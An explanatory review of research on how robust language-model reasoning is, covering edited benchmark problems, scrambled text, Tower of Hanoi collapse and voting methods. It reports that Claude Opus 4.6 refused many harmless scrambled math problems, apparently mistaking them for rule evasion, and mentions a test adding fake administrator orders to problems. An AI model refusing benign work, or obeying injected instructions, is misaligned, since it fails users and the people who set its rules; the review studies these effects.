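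To see how this can happen, suppose a model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, so average accuracy with one attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts, though, the original model almost certainly solves both problems at least once, while the trained model solves only one. If real training works this way, a reasoning model could be worse than its predecessor on unusual problems that need a rare approach, and sampling it more times would not fix this.

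Wen, Liu and colleagues replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) that many of the original models' successes after many attempts come from flawed working that happens to reach the right number. Answers on the AIME are integers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. When Wen, Liu and colleagues also required correct working, as graded by another model, the trained models stayed ahead. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They inspected some of the working by hand and found valid solutions to most of the hard problems they examined.

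The other main reply is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. It solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it got. Both sides used models far smaller than today's leading ones, so their results may not carry over to the much larger runs used to train those.

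Training that only sharpens abilities a model already has could still transfer. For example, it might make the model more likely to check whether a "digit" has come out as 10. The model could already do this, but doing it more often would help on every variant of the digit problem. The size of the benefit depends on how widely the model applies what it has learned.

### How training shapes longer reasoning

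Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 tries to identify when a model will learn a procedure that carries over. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond What Seems Necessary* that allowing longer reasoning during training can push a model toward more general solutions, because an answer built by repeating one step has to obey constraints that a memorized answer doesn't.

A small example illustrates the argument. Suppose a rule on three points sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2, and 2 back to 0, and the training data show only where 0 and 1 go. A learner that can choose any rule might send 2 to any of the three points. If the learner must instead build its rule by repeating a single step four times, it can't send 2 to 1, because that would swap 1 and 2, and no step on three points can swap two of them when repeated four times. It also can't leave 2 where it is, so the only rule that still fits the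 training data is the true one.

Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on polynomial equations, with different limits on how many tokens it could write. Accuracy on new polynomial equations stopped improving once the training limit reached 256 tokens, while accuracy on a different topic, mixed arithmetic, kept improving up to the largest limit, 4,096. This was true even when every model could write 4,096 tokens at test time, so the difference came from training. Models trained with smaller limits had learned to answer with little working, which was good enough for the equations but carried over less well to arithmetic. They don't claim that this always happens, and they note that some shortcuts could survive longer training.

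Longer reasoning can also make errors grow if the training data don't match the new problem. Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, prove this for a simplified transformer that estimates the coefficients of a linear equation from examples. Each reasoning step corrects the previous estimate, and training determines the size of the correction. The paper treats each independent direction of variation in the data as a skill. In the simplest case, each step multiplies the error for a skill by about 1 − s/g, where s is the skill's strength in the new task and g is its strength in the training data.

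If s is half of g, each step halves the error, and after ten steps almost none is left. If s is three times g, each step overshoots and doubles the error, which becomes 1,024 times larger after ten steps. The error starts to grow once s exceeds 2g. In this model, extra reasoning helps with skills that the training data covered well enough and does harm when a task relies heavily on skills that the data barely covered.

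Javanmard and colleagues also tested the idea on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy on greatest common divisors (GCDs) and another on polynomial roots, then gave both copies and the original model GCD problems.

| Model | Accuracy with under 1,000 characters of working | Accuracy with 1,000 to 2,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.4% | 27.2% |
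| Trained on GCDs | 75.0% | 38.4% |
| Trained on polynomial roots | 29.0% | 20.8% |

The researchers conclude that longer reasoning helped the model with relevant training and hurt the model without it. The table is weaker evidence than the theorem, because they observed the length of the working but didn't control it. Harder problems probably led to longer working, and the columns contain different problems for different models. Even the copy trained on GCDs did much worse when it wrote more. A direct test would give the same model the same problems at several levels of effort.

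## Edited versions of known problems

Researchers usually edit problems that models already do well on, then run each model at one test-time compute setting. This measures the robustness gap at that setting, but not how the gap changes with compute. When researchers have varied compute, they have mostly drawn more samples rather than let a model reason for longer.

The better models now lose little accuracy when an edit changes only a problem's wording. They lose more when an edit changes the method required to solve the problem, though part of that loss is because the edited problems are harder.

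### Rewording and irrelevant sentences

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), an early example of this research, turned 100 grade-school word problems into templates to swap in new names and numbers. It also added clauses that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. In the digit problem, such a clause might be "ten of the numbers start with 1", which is true but leaves the answer at 54. According to Golsefid, adding one such clause cut accuracy by up to 65%.

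Golsefid later made different edits to the same 100 problems and tested four models on them. The scores for edited problems below give more weight to heavier edits.

| Model | Unedited | Reworded | Irrelevant sentences added | Conflicting instructions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.5% | 96.6% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 91.7% | 94.7% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3% | 86.7% | 68.3% | 69.2% |
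| Phi-4-mini | 72.3% | 68.5% | 72.9% | 56.1% |

Adding irrelevant sentences made almost no difference to three of the models, including Phi-4-mini, the weakest. Only GPT-4o mini did much worse. The sentences differed from the clauses in *GSM-Symbolic*, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the weakness is no longer widespread.

Conflicting instructions did more harm. They ranged from mild hints at a wrong operation to fake orders from an administrator. This edit may not belong with the others, because a model that obeys what looks like an instruction isn't necessarily reasoning badly.

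Golsefid ran each model at a single setting, so the study gives no evidence about the effect of compute. o4-mini also scored 98% on the unedited problems and about 97% on most of the edited ones, so it made few errors that extra compute could have fixed.

### Scrambled text

Golikov and colleagues used much stranger edits on much harder problems. They applied 13 kinds of reversible edits to the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Some replace words, for example by swapping them for their opposites and supplying a glossary. Some interleave two problems by line, word or character and require the answer to only one. Others reverse the order of the sentences, the words, or the letters within each word, so that "Count the numbers" becomes "tnuoC eht srebmun". The rest arrange the text on a grid, where it might zigzag between rows, run around the edge of a rectangle, or snake back and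 forth.

The tests covered three proprietary models and five open-weight ones, each at one setting. Across the 13 changes, scores fell by an average of only 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at its "xhigh" effort setting, and 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They fell much further for two of the open-weight models, by 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. Qwen3 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored zero on some changes that break words into separate characters.

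Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running at its maximum effort setting, lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. A refusal is still a failure for the user, but it is weak evidence about how well the model reasons.

The limit of 32,000 tokens per response probably explains some of the open-weight models' failures. When the text ran around a rectangle, Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens and solved no problems, so many of its attempts must have reached or nearly reached the limit. The limit explains fewer of Qwen3's failures. On text that snaked up and down the columns of a grid, Qwen3 averaged 13,000 tokens and solved about 1% of problems. At that average, at most 41% of its attempts can have reached the limit, so most stopped on their own with a wrong answer.

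### Is unscrambling text a reasoning test?

One objection to these results is that they measure a model's skill at decoding text rather than at mathematics, and some of the study's own numbers support this. On the 2024 AIME, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text snaked across the rows of a grid but only 65% when it snaked down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the 34-point difference must come from the decoding, including any tokens the decoding used up.

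Language models are poorly suited to this kind of decoding because scrambling the letters replaces familiar tokens with unfamiliar fragments. All eight models did fairly well on the changes that substitute words and leave the letters in order.

A model's score is the share of problems it decodes correctly multiplied by the share of those it then solves. A model that decodes 50% and solves 90% of those would score 45%, and so would one that decodes 90% and solves 50% of those, although only the second is weak at mathematics. Golikov and colleagues scored only the final answer, so their results can't distinguish the two. Asking the models to write out the decoded problem, and scoring that separately, would have distinguished them.

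However, the prompt states the rule for nearly every change, and applying a stated rule to a few hundred characters takes multiple steps, so writing out the work should help. Some models wrote thousands of tokens and still failed. Their failure shows a real limitation, but it differs from failing to recognize a familiar problem in new words.

A model in an agent loop could also remove most of the gap with very little compute by writing a short program to undo each change. The word substitutions are therefore better evidence about robust reasoning than the scrambled letters, and they reduced performance much less.

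### Several problems in one prompt

Golikov and colleagues ran another experiment with no decoding. They put several unrelated, unedited AIME problems into one prompt, asked the model to solve all of them, and scored only the last. They also raised the token limit to 128,000.

Accuracy on the last problem fell for every open-weight model, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. The proprietary models lost less accuracy, but the researchers tested them only on a single problem and on a sequence of four. A long chain of reasoning also fills the context with earlier working, some of which is no longer useful. If this old working makes later steps less accurate, it partly offsets the benefits of more test-time compute.

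The researchers attribute the errors to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. In three of the open-weight models, the middle and later layers still gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems while the model worked on the last one. This doesn't prove that attention caused the errors, because models might also put less work into each problem when they have several to do. A stronger test would block attention to the earlier problems and check whether accuracy recovers.

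### Voting on misspelled problems

Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025), in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, did vary the amount of compute. They took six open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and four sets of mathematics problems, and added either random punctuation or spelling mistakes. The most damaging mistakes were real ones from the edit histories of Wikipedia pages. For each question, they drew up to 25 independent answers from the same model and took the most common. (They call each sample an "agent", but the samples don't interact.)

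Replacing a single answer with a vote among ten raised average accuracy from 68.8% to 78.9% on the clean problems and from 60.6% to 70.2% on the ones with Wikipedia misspellings. The gap between the two barely changed, from 8.2 points to 8.7.

That average hides some differences between models:

| Model | Clean accuracy, one answer | Gap, one answer (points) | Gap, vote among ten (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
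| Mistral 7B | 39.5% | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2% | 7.4 | 10.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.1% | 12.0 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.6% | 10.7 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80.0% | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.1% | 7.0 | 6.5 |

The gap widened for the two weakest models and stayed the same or narrowed slightly for the others. This roughly matches the pattern in the earlier example of S-shaped accuracy curves.

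On average, the models needed a vote among five to ten answers to do as well on misspelled problems as they did on clean ones with a single answer, which is a compute multiplier of five to ten.

In some cases, no number of votes would have made up for the misspellings. On the mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, Qwen3 14B scored 82.2% with one answer to each clean question. On the misspelled questions, its score leveled off at about 80.5% from ten votes onward. Alavi and colleagues suggest that a misspelling pushes all the samples toward the same wrong answer, which then wins the vote.

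Some of the misspellings may also have damaged the questions. In one well-known problem, a woman has 16 eggs, eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, earning $18. In the misspelled version, the part about baking became "Rand bakes muffins por heir friends every days Width four". A model subtracted the three eggs but not the four, and answered $26. A patient reader can still work out what the sentence means, but slightly worse misspellings could remove information that no amount of compute would restore.

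None of the six models was near the frontier even in 2025, and the researchers varied only the number of votes. A reasoning model could use a longer chain of thought to correct the spelling before doing the mathematics, which a vote among short answers can't do.

### Renamed and rewritten Putnam problems

The Putnam is a hard mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Wan and Zhai edited all 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024 and gave 18 models one attempt at each.

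Four of the five edits only rename the variables. The new names are descriptive, irrelevant, misleading or random. With a random name, a radius called r might become "qzxwvtnp". Random names lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 78.4% to 72.9% and o3's from 51.5% to 46.8%. Average accuracy across all 18 models fell from about 28% to 25%.

The researchers also measured how often a model missed an edited problem after solving the original. With random names, the rate was 36%, although accuracy fell by only three points. The selection trap inflates the rate, which counts only problems the model had originally solved. Losing 36% of those would lower accuracy by about ten points, so the models must have gained back about seven points on problems they had originally missed. Random names don't make a problem easier, so most of the switching in both directions is probably chance.

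The fifth edit changes a problem's setting and answer but keeps the plan of the proof. In one example, the original problem is to find the best proportions of a buoy with a cone at each end, and the rewrite removes one cone. The solver still has to write formulas for the surface area and volume, eliminate a variable and differentiate, but the best ratio of height to radius changes from about 0.89 to 1.55.

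These rewrites lowered the models' scores much more, by about ten points on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 63.5% and o3 to 38.6%. Hao, Wan and Zhai conclude that the main remaining weakness of language models in advanced mathematics is difficulty carrying a plan over to a new setting, and that stronger models still have it.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the overall results make it appear, because many of the rewrites are harder than the originals. The researchers had a DeepSeek model compare each pair without seeing how other models had done on it. It judged 487 rewrites harder, 537 equally hard and 27 easier. On the 537 pairs judged equally hard, average accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, from 21.5% to 18.1%. Renaming lowered accuracy on the same problems by slightly less, between 0.2 and 2.0 points. A model's judgment of difficulty is also only a rough guide.

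The gap between scores on the original and edited problems doesn't narrow for stronger models in percentage points, but it does as a share of the original score. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19% of its original score, while the much weaker Kimi K2 lost 53%.

A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was tested on a sample of 100 problems. On the 76 pairs where it gave usable answers to both versions, its accuracy fell from 56.6% on the originals to 32.9% on the rewrites. That is a bigger drop than any of the 18 models tested earlier had over the full set, although the sample is small. Chance alone is unlikely to explain drops of this size. The researchers ran a related model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, three times on the same sample, and the rewrites lowered its accuracy by 20 to 26 points each time.

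The study didn't vary reasoning effort or the number of samples. The closest it came was testing a mathematics agent that could run Python. The agent solved 11 of 40 original problems and 8 of the 40 rewrites, but 40 problems are too few to show whether tools help.

In another experiment, the researchers took edited problems that four models had failed after solving the originals, and gave the models the opening of an expert's solution. The models solved more of the renamed problems this way than by simply trying again. Giving a model the opening of its own earlier correct solution, with the variables renamed, had no clear benefit over trying again. On the renamed problems, then, the models may have been missing a useful idea that the expert's opening supplied. On the rewritten problems, even the expert's opening made no clear difference.

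### When the familiar method stops working

An edit can also make the original method wrong. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a benchmark drawn from American high school competitions. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each problem, changing as few words as possible. The simple version has a new answer but can be solved with the same method. The hard version needs a different, more difficult method.

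In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. The task is to find the probability that those three are in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and ten of those choices give consecutive seats, one for each possible person in the middle. The answer is 10/120, or 1/12.

In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the first presenter sits next to the second, and the second next to the third. The three must still be in consecutive seats, but now the person in the middle also has to present second. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. Any of the ten people can be in the middle, and the two neighbors can present in either order, so 20 of the choices qualify. The answer is 20/720, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1/12, which is the answer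 to the original problem, where the three only have to be in consecutive seats.

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models, none of them newer than 2024:

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

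The three reasoning models, at the top of the table, had almost no trouble with the simple versions. Some older models struggled with them, and contamination is a likely reason. MetaMath-13B solved 32% of the originals that came from MATH's training set but only 7% of their simple versions. On problems from the test set, which it was less likely to have seen, it scored 5% on the originals and 8% on the simple versions.

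Every model did worse on the hard versions, but those were designed to be harder, so the drop alone doesn't show that models were applying memorized methods. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors and judged that 40% came from memorization. If that share holds for all 60 of its errors on the hard versions, memorized methods lowered its score by about nine points, or roughly half the drop. But because they read only 20 errors, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 64%.

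What counts as memorization is also a matter of judgment. One original problem is to find all the integers that satisfy an equation. Its hard version changes the equation and requires only the smallest integer. o1-mini correctly found both solutions to the new equation, 10 and 13, but misread the question and gave both instead of just 10.

### Would more compute fix these errors?

Huang and colleagues drew repeated samples from only three of their 18 models, and only one of those, o1-mini, was a reasoning model. They also reran the two examples above 20 times each and found that the models failed only some of the time. o1-mini solved the integer problem in 75% of its attempts, so a vote among 25 attempts would be right more than 99% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the round-table problem in 50% of its attempts and used the original method in about 15%, so the right answer would probably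 win a vote on that problem too. Two examples aren't enough to tell how common this is, but they show that a model can sometimes apply the wrong method without doing so most of the time.

Looking up a similar solved problem is another way to spend compute, and it had mixed effects here. When the researchers put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 77% on the simple versions but only from 39% to 43% on the hard ones. o1-mini's accuracy on the hard versions didn't change, because it solved 24 problems it had previously missed and missed 24 it had previously solved. Some of that switching must be chance, but in other cases the old solution apparently misled the model. A system that retrieves similar problems automatically would face the same risk, because the hard versions are worded so much like the originals that a search by text similarity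 nearly always ranks the original first.

Running code looks more promising. The researchers didn't allow it because they found that a brute-force program trivially solves many of the problems. For the round-table problem, a program could list all 720 ordered choices and count the 20 that qualify. The model would still have to translate the new condition into code correctly, but it wouldn't need to notice that the old method no longer works.

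## Larger and harder instances of the same puzzle

The hard versions in *MATH-Perturb* changed the method as well as the difficulty, so a drop in accuracy had several possible causes. Some puzzles can grow much larger while the rules and the method stay the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The goal is to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one.

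To move n disks in the Tower of Hanoi, you move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and move the other n − 1 on top of it. The number of moves M(n) is therefore 2M(n − 1) + 1, which works out to 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. A short program can check every move, so grading doesn't depend on an answer key that might contain errors.

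### Apple's experiment

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used puzzles like this to argue that reasoning models have a basic limit. They tested models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks. The researchers ran each puzzle size 25 times, giving the models no tools and up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

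"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with V3, its counterpart without long reasoning. When both models in a pair got the same total number of tokens, the standard models did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. The extra reasoning moved the collapse to a larger puzzle size but didn't prevent it. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models collapsed at around eight disks.

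As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer reasoning, but they wrote less near the size where they started failing. They were mostly far below the token limit, so raising it would probably not have helped. The drop in length was steepest for OpenAI's o3-mini and milder for Claude.

Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no meaningful difference on the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble carrying out a method as well as finding one. This conclusion is fair for the Tower of Hanoi, where the prompt gave the full recursive method. But for Checker Jumping, the prompt gave only a trial-and-error search that backs out of dead ends, so the models still had to find the solution themselves.

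### How small errors add up

A model's accuracy can collapse on larger instances even if it understands the puzzle. If it gets each move right with independent probability p, and one wrong move ruins the solution, it solves the n-disk puzzle with probability p^(2ⁿ − 1).

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
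| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |

Adding a disk roughly squares the chance of success, because the model has to solve the smaller puzzle twice. Squaring lowers 97% only to 94%, but it lowers 36% to 13% and 13% to 2%. A constant error rate per move therefore looks like a sudden collapse when success is plotted against the number of disks.

DeepSeek-R1's results fit this model quite well. It succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks, which implies an error rate of about 0.7% per move. At that rate it should succeed in about 3% of attempts at nine disks, which is where Shojaee and colleagues report that its accuracy collapsed.

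*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests the idea more directly. Models had to give the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disk labels shuffled so that a memorized solution wouldn't work. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, and the curve matched the one expected from the accumulation of small random errors. The paper concludes that the collapse isn't a failure of reasoning.

Shojaee and colleagues reject a related explanation, that randomness in how models pick tokens causes the collapse. They ran R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token, and it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out only randomness as the cause, because a model without it can still get one position in 150 wrong, and longer solutions pass through more positions.

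However, the error rate isn't always constant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), the older model GPT-4o solved 78% of permutation puzzles that needed 10 steps, 34% of those that needed 30, and under 10% of those that needed more than 50. A constant error rate would have given about 47% at 30 steps and 29% at 50, so errors became more frequent as the solutions got longer. Prompting models to reason longer raised accuracy by less than two percentage points.

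One possible reason is that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning. In models without long reasoning, removing the earlier history from the prompt reduced the effect. Telling models to check their own answers didn't fully eliminate it.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The best-known reply to the Apple study, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), came within days and argued that the experiment measured how much models would write. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit, but the solution for 13 takes about 82,000.

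The token limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the solution takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit, but suggests that the models chose to stop early. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models made wrong moves long before the end. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. A model that merely stopped early would leave a correct but incomplete list of moves. The reply is convincing for mid-sized puzzles, and the team dropped the sizes above 12 disks, where the limit could matter.

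Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was stronger. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, yet the study counted every attempt as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases but maintain that the result stands because most models already fail with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 trips.

A July 2025 replication casts doubt on how general that early failure was. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable River Crossing puzzles, with ten attempts at each. The model had little trouble with two or three pairs in a two-person boat, or with up to 100 pairs in a four-person boat.

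Lawsen also objects to using the number of moves to measure difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each move. Every other move shifts the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction, and each move in between is the only legal one that leaves that disk alone. Blocks World solutions are much shorter, but each move offers many choices. The Blocks World prompt also asked for the *shortest* solution, which is much harder to find than a valid one, although the grader accepted any valid solution. Models may have wasted effort on a requirement that didn't affect their score.

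Shojaee and colleagues found that models could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed after about four in River Crossing. They suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rarer in training data. They also say that their measure of complexity is mainly for comparing sizes of the same puzzle.

### One stage or one move at a time

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position where the last one ended. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Because each answer was short, this is good evidence that output length was not the main problem, but errors can accumulate across short answers just as they do within a long one.

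In another setup, two copies of the model took turns. This worked worse, with trouble starting at only four disks. Even on puzzles they couldn't solve, the copies kept writing at length, which used more compute, but they mostly made legal moves that went in circles and brought them no closer to the goal.

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (October 2025), Su, Marques and colleagues let models play the puzzle through software. The models made one move at a time, and the software blocked illegal moves and showed them the new position. Performance still collapsed, and with fewer disks than when the models wrote the whole solution at once. The models often returned to earlier positions and repeated the same moves.

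Accumulating errors can't explain this result in the same way. The software kept track of the disks, and a bad but legal move can be undone, so one mistake didn't ruin the attempt. The models were failing to plan. However, Su and colleagues appear to have connected only the standard versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to the software, not reasoning models, and they ran each test once. A reasoning model could plan before each move, so this experiment doesn't show that interaction is useless for reasoning models.

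### Correcting errors along the way

A model that catches and repairs nine out of ten errors moves one column to the right in the table of success rates above. Each tenfold cut in the error rate adds about 3.3 disks to the puzzle size the model can handle, because log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3.

One way to buy such a cut is to ask for each move several times and vote. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, all the wrong votes agree with each other, and voting continues until one answer leads by m votes. The right answer wins with probability

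1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^m)

If p is 92%, a lead of three votes gives an error rate of about 0.07% per move. A lead of seven gives about one error in 27 million moves, so a model would complete a 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, about 96% of the time. A lead of seven takes only about eight votes per move on average. Meyerson and colleagues used this kind of voting in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), giving each step of the Tower of Hanoi to a separate model call.

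Pushkin and Abbé (2026) explain in *LEAD* why the method worked there but doesn't work everywhere. They gave o4-mini the solution strategy and asked for one move at a time, along with the resulting position. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the model's error rate was at most 8% on every step, so voting could remove the errors. In Checker Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but the model got a few steps wrong more than half the time once there were 12 checkers on each side.

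If p is 40% on such a step, the right answer wins 23% of the time when the required lead is three, and only 6% when it is seven. A single step like this is enough to ruin the solution.

The errors were simple mistakes in writing down the new position. o4-mini often left a checker out of a long row of red ones, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers, but they didn't test this.

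Instead, whenever the model's votes on the next move disagreed, they had it predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it. They threw out predictions that contradicted moves already made and took a vote among the rest. A model that usually gets a hard step wrong when it starts there may get it right when it starts from an easier, earlier position.

With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of attempts with 13 checkers on each side, where ordinary voting on each step failed. GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort, solved it in every attempt with 16 checkers and in 80% of attempts with 17. At 13 checkers, where a solution takes 195 moves, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting. Extra compute helped the models solve larger puzzles here, but only because the researchers changed how the models used it.

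### Writing a program instead

A program avoids most of these errors. Lawsen asked several models to write a function that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Accuracy was very high, and the answers took under 5,000 tokens. He ran only a few trials, but the result isn't surprising, because the recursive function is a few lines long whether there are three disks or 15. The chance of a mistake in it therefore doesn't grow with the number of disks, and the computer carries out the moves almost without error.

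Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test the models' own reasoning. Standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one may show only that the model remembers it. They compare allowing tools to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand.

The two tests measure different abilities. A model that fails to work out the moves for eight disks step by step, but writes a correct program, can't be trusted with long calculations when it can't run code. It still has a method that works at every size, so for someone who needs the puzzle solved, the program closes the robustness gap with very little compute.

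### Where the collapse is now

Newer models can solve harder instances without tools. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles with five or more levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Average accuracy fell most sharply between levels 3 and 4.

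The models' ranking varied a lot between puzzles. GPT-5 Pro led overall, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got past level 4 on the Tower of Hanoi. On logic formulas, GPT-5 Pro was perfect up to level 6, while most of the others failed from level 3. Nearly every model failed at every level of Sudoku. The grader rejected any answer in the wrong format, so some of those failures may have little to do with reasoning.

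Utsho and colleagues argue that a model following a real algorithm would get worse gradually, and that a sudden collapse points to pattern matching. But their own formula for accumulating errors predicts a sudden collapse on the Tower of Hanoi for any solver with a constant error rate. The shape of the curve therefore can't show which kind of reasoning a model uses.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* measured how many steps models could carry out in one answer when each step only required looking something up and combining it with a running result. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. A seven-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 127 moves, so Gemini's result roughly fits with its failure at around eight disks. If Tower of Hanoi moves were as easy as these steps, GPT-5's result would correspond to about 11 disks.

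The best models of 2025 could probably handle about 10 or 11 disks in a single answer. All the models in these tests are about a year old or older, so the limit has probably risen since. With voting on each step, the limit was already above a million moves in 2025, and with code there is no practical limit on puzzle size.

### Harder without being larger

A larger puzzle isn't always harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but it struggled most with five pairs and a three-person boat. The large puzzle has a simple repeating solution, in which one pair stays with the boat and ferries the other pairs across one at a time. That takes 197 trips, but each requires little thought. With five pairs and the three-person boat, the solver has to find one of the few sequences that work.

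3-SAT logic puzzles separate size from hardness more precisely. For example, a solver might have to choose which of ten dishes to put on a menu. Each guest has three wishes, such as "include nachos" or "leave out pie", and is satisfied if at least one is met. The solver must find a menu that satisfies every guest or report that none exists.

There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible menus. If the wishes are random, a given menu has a one in eight chance of disappointing a given guest, so the expected number of menus that satisfy m guests is 1,024 × (7/8)^m. With 20 guests, that is about 71, and a solver can easily find one. With 80 guests, it is about 0.02, and contradictions tend to show up quickly. With 43 guests, it is about three. There may be a few solutions or none, and it takes a careful search to find out which.

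Large random problems go from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable at about 4.267 guests per dish, a change researchers call a phase transition. Conventional solving programs also take longest near this ratio.

*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on about 5,000 problems with up to ten variables (the dishes in this example). Four of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on the easy problems on both sides of the transition but fell to about 10% accuracy near it. Some of their success on the easy problems may come from shortcuts, such as guessing that a long list of guests can't all be satisfied.

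DeepSeek-R1 was the only reasoning model in the main comparison. It also did worse near the transition, but it was still more accurate there than the other models were on the easy problems. It wrote more on the harder problems, and its reasoning resembled a search, with guesses, contradictions and returns to earlier choices. This is better evidence for longer reasoning than the Apple study provides, because the hard problems had few shortcuts. But Hazra and colleagues didn't test one model with several compute budgets, so R1's advantage over V3 combines the effects of its training and its longer reasoning.

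R1's failures suggest that more compute would fix some errors but not others. It sometimes stopped before trying every option, which a longer search could fix. In other cases it overlooked one of 48 conditions, or went back to an earlier choice but kept treating a later one as settled. Its reasoning was also less organized when the problem was about menus than when it was a list of numbers, although the logic was the same.

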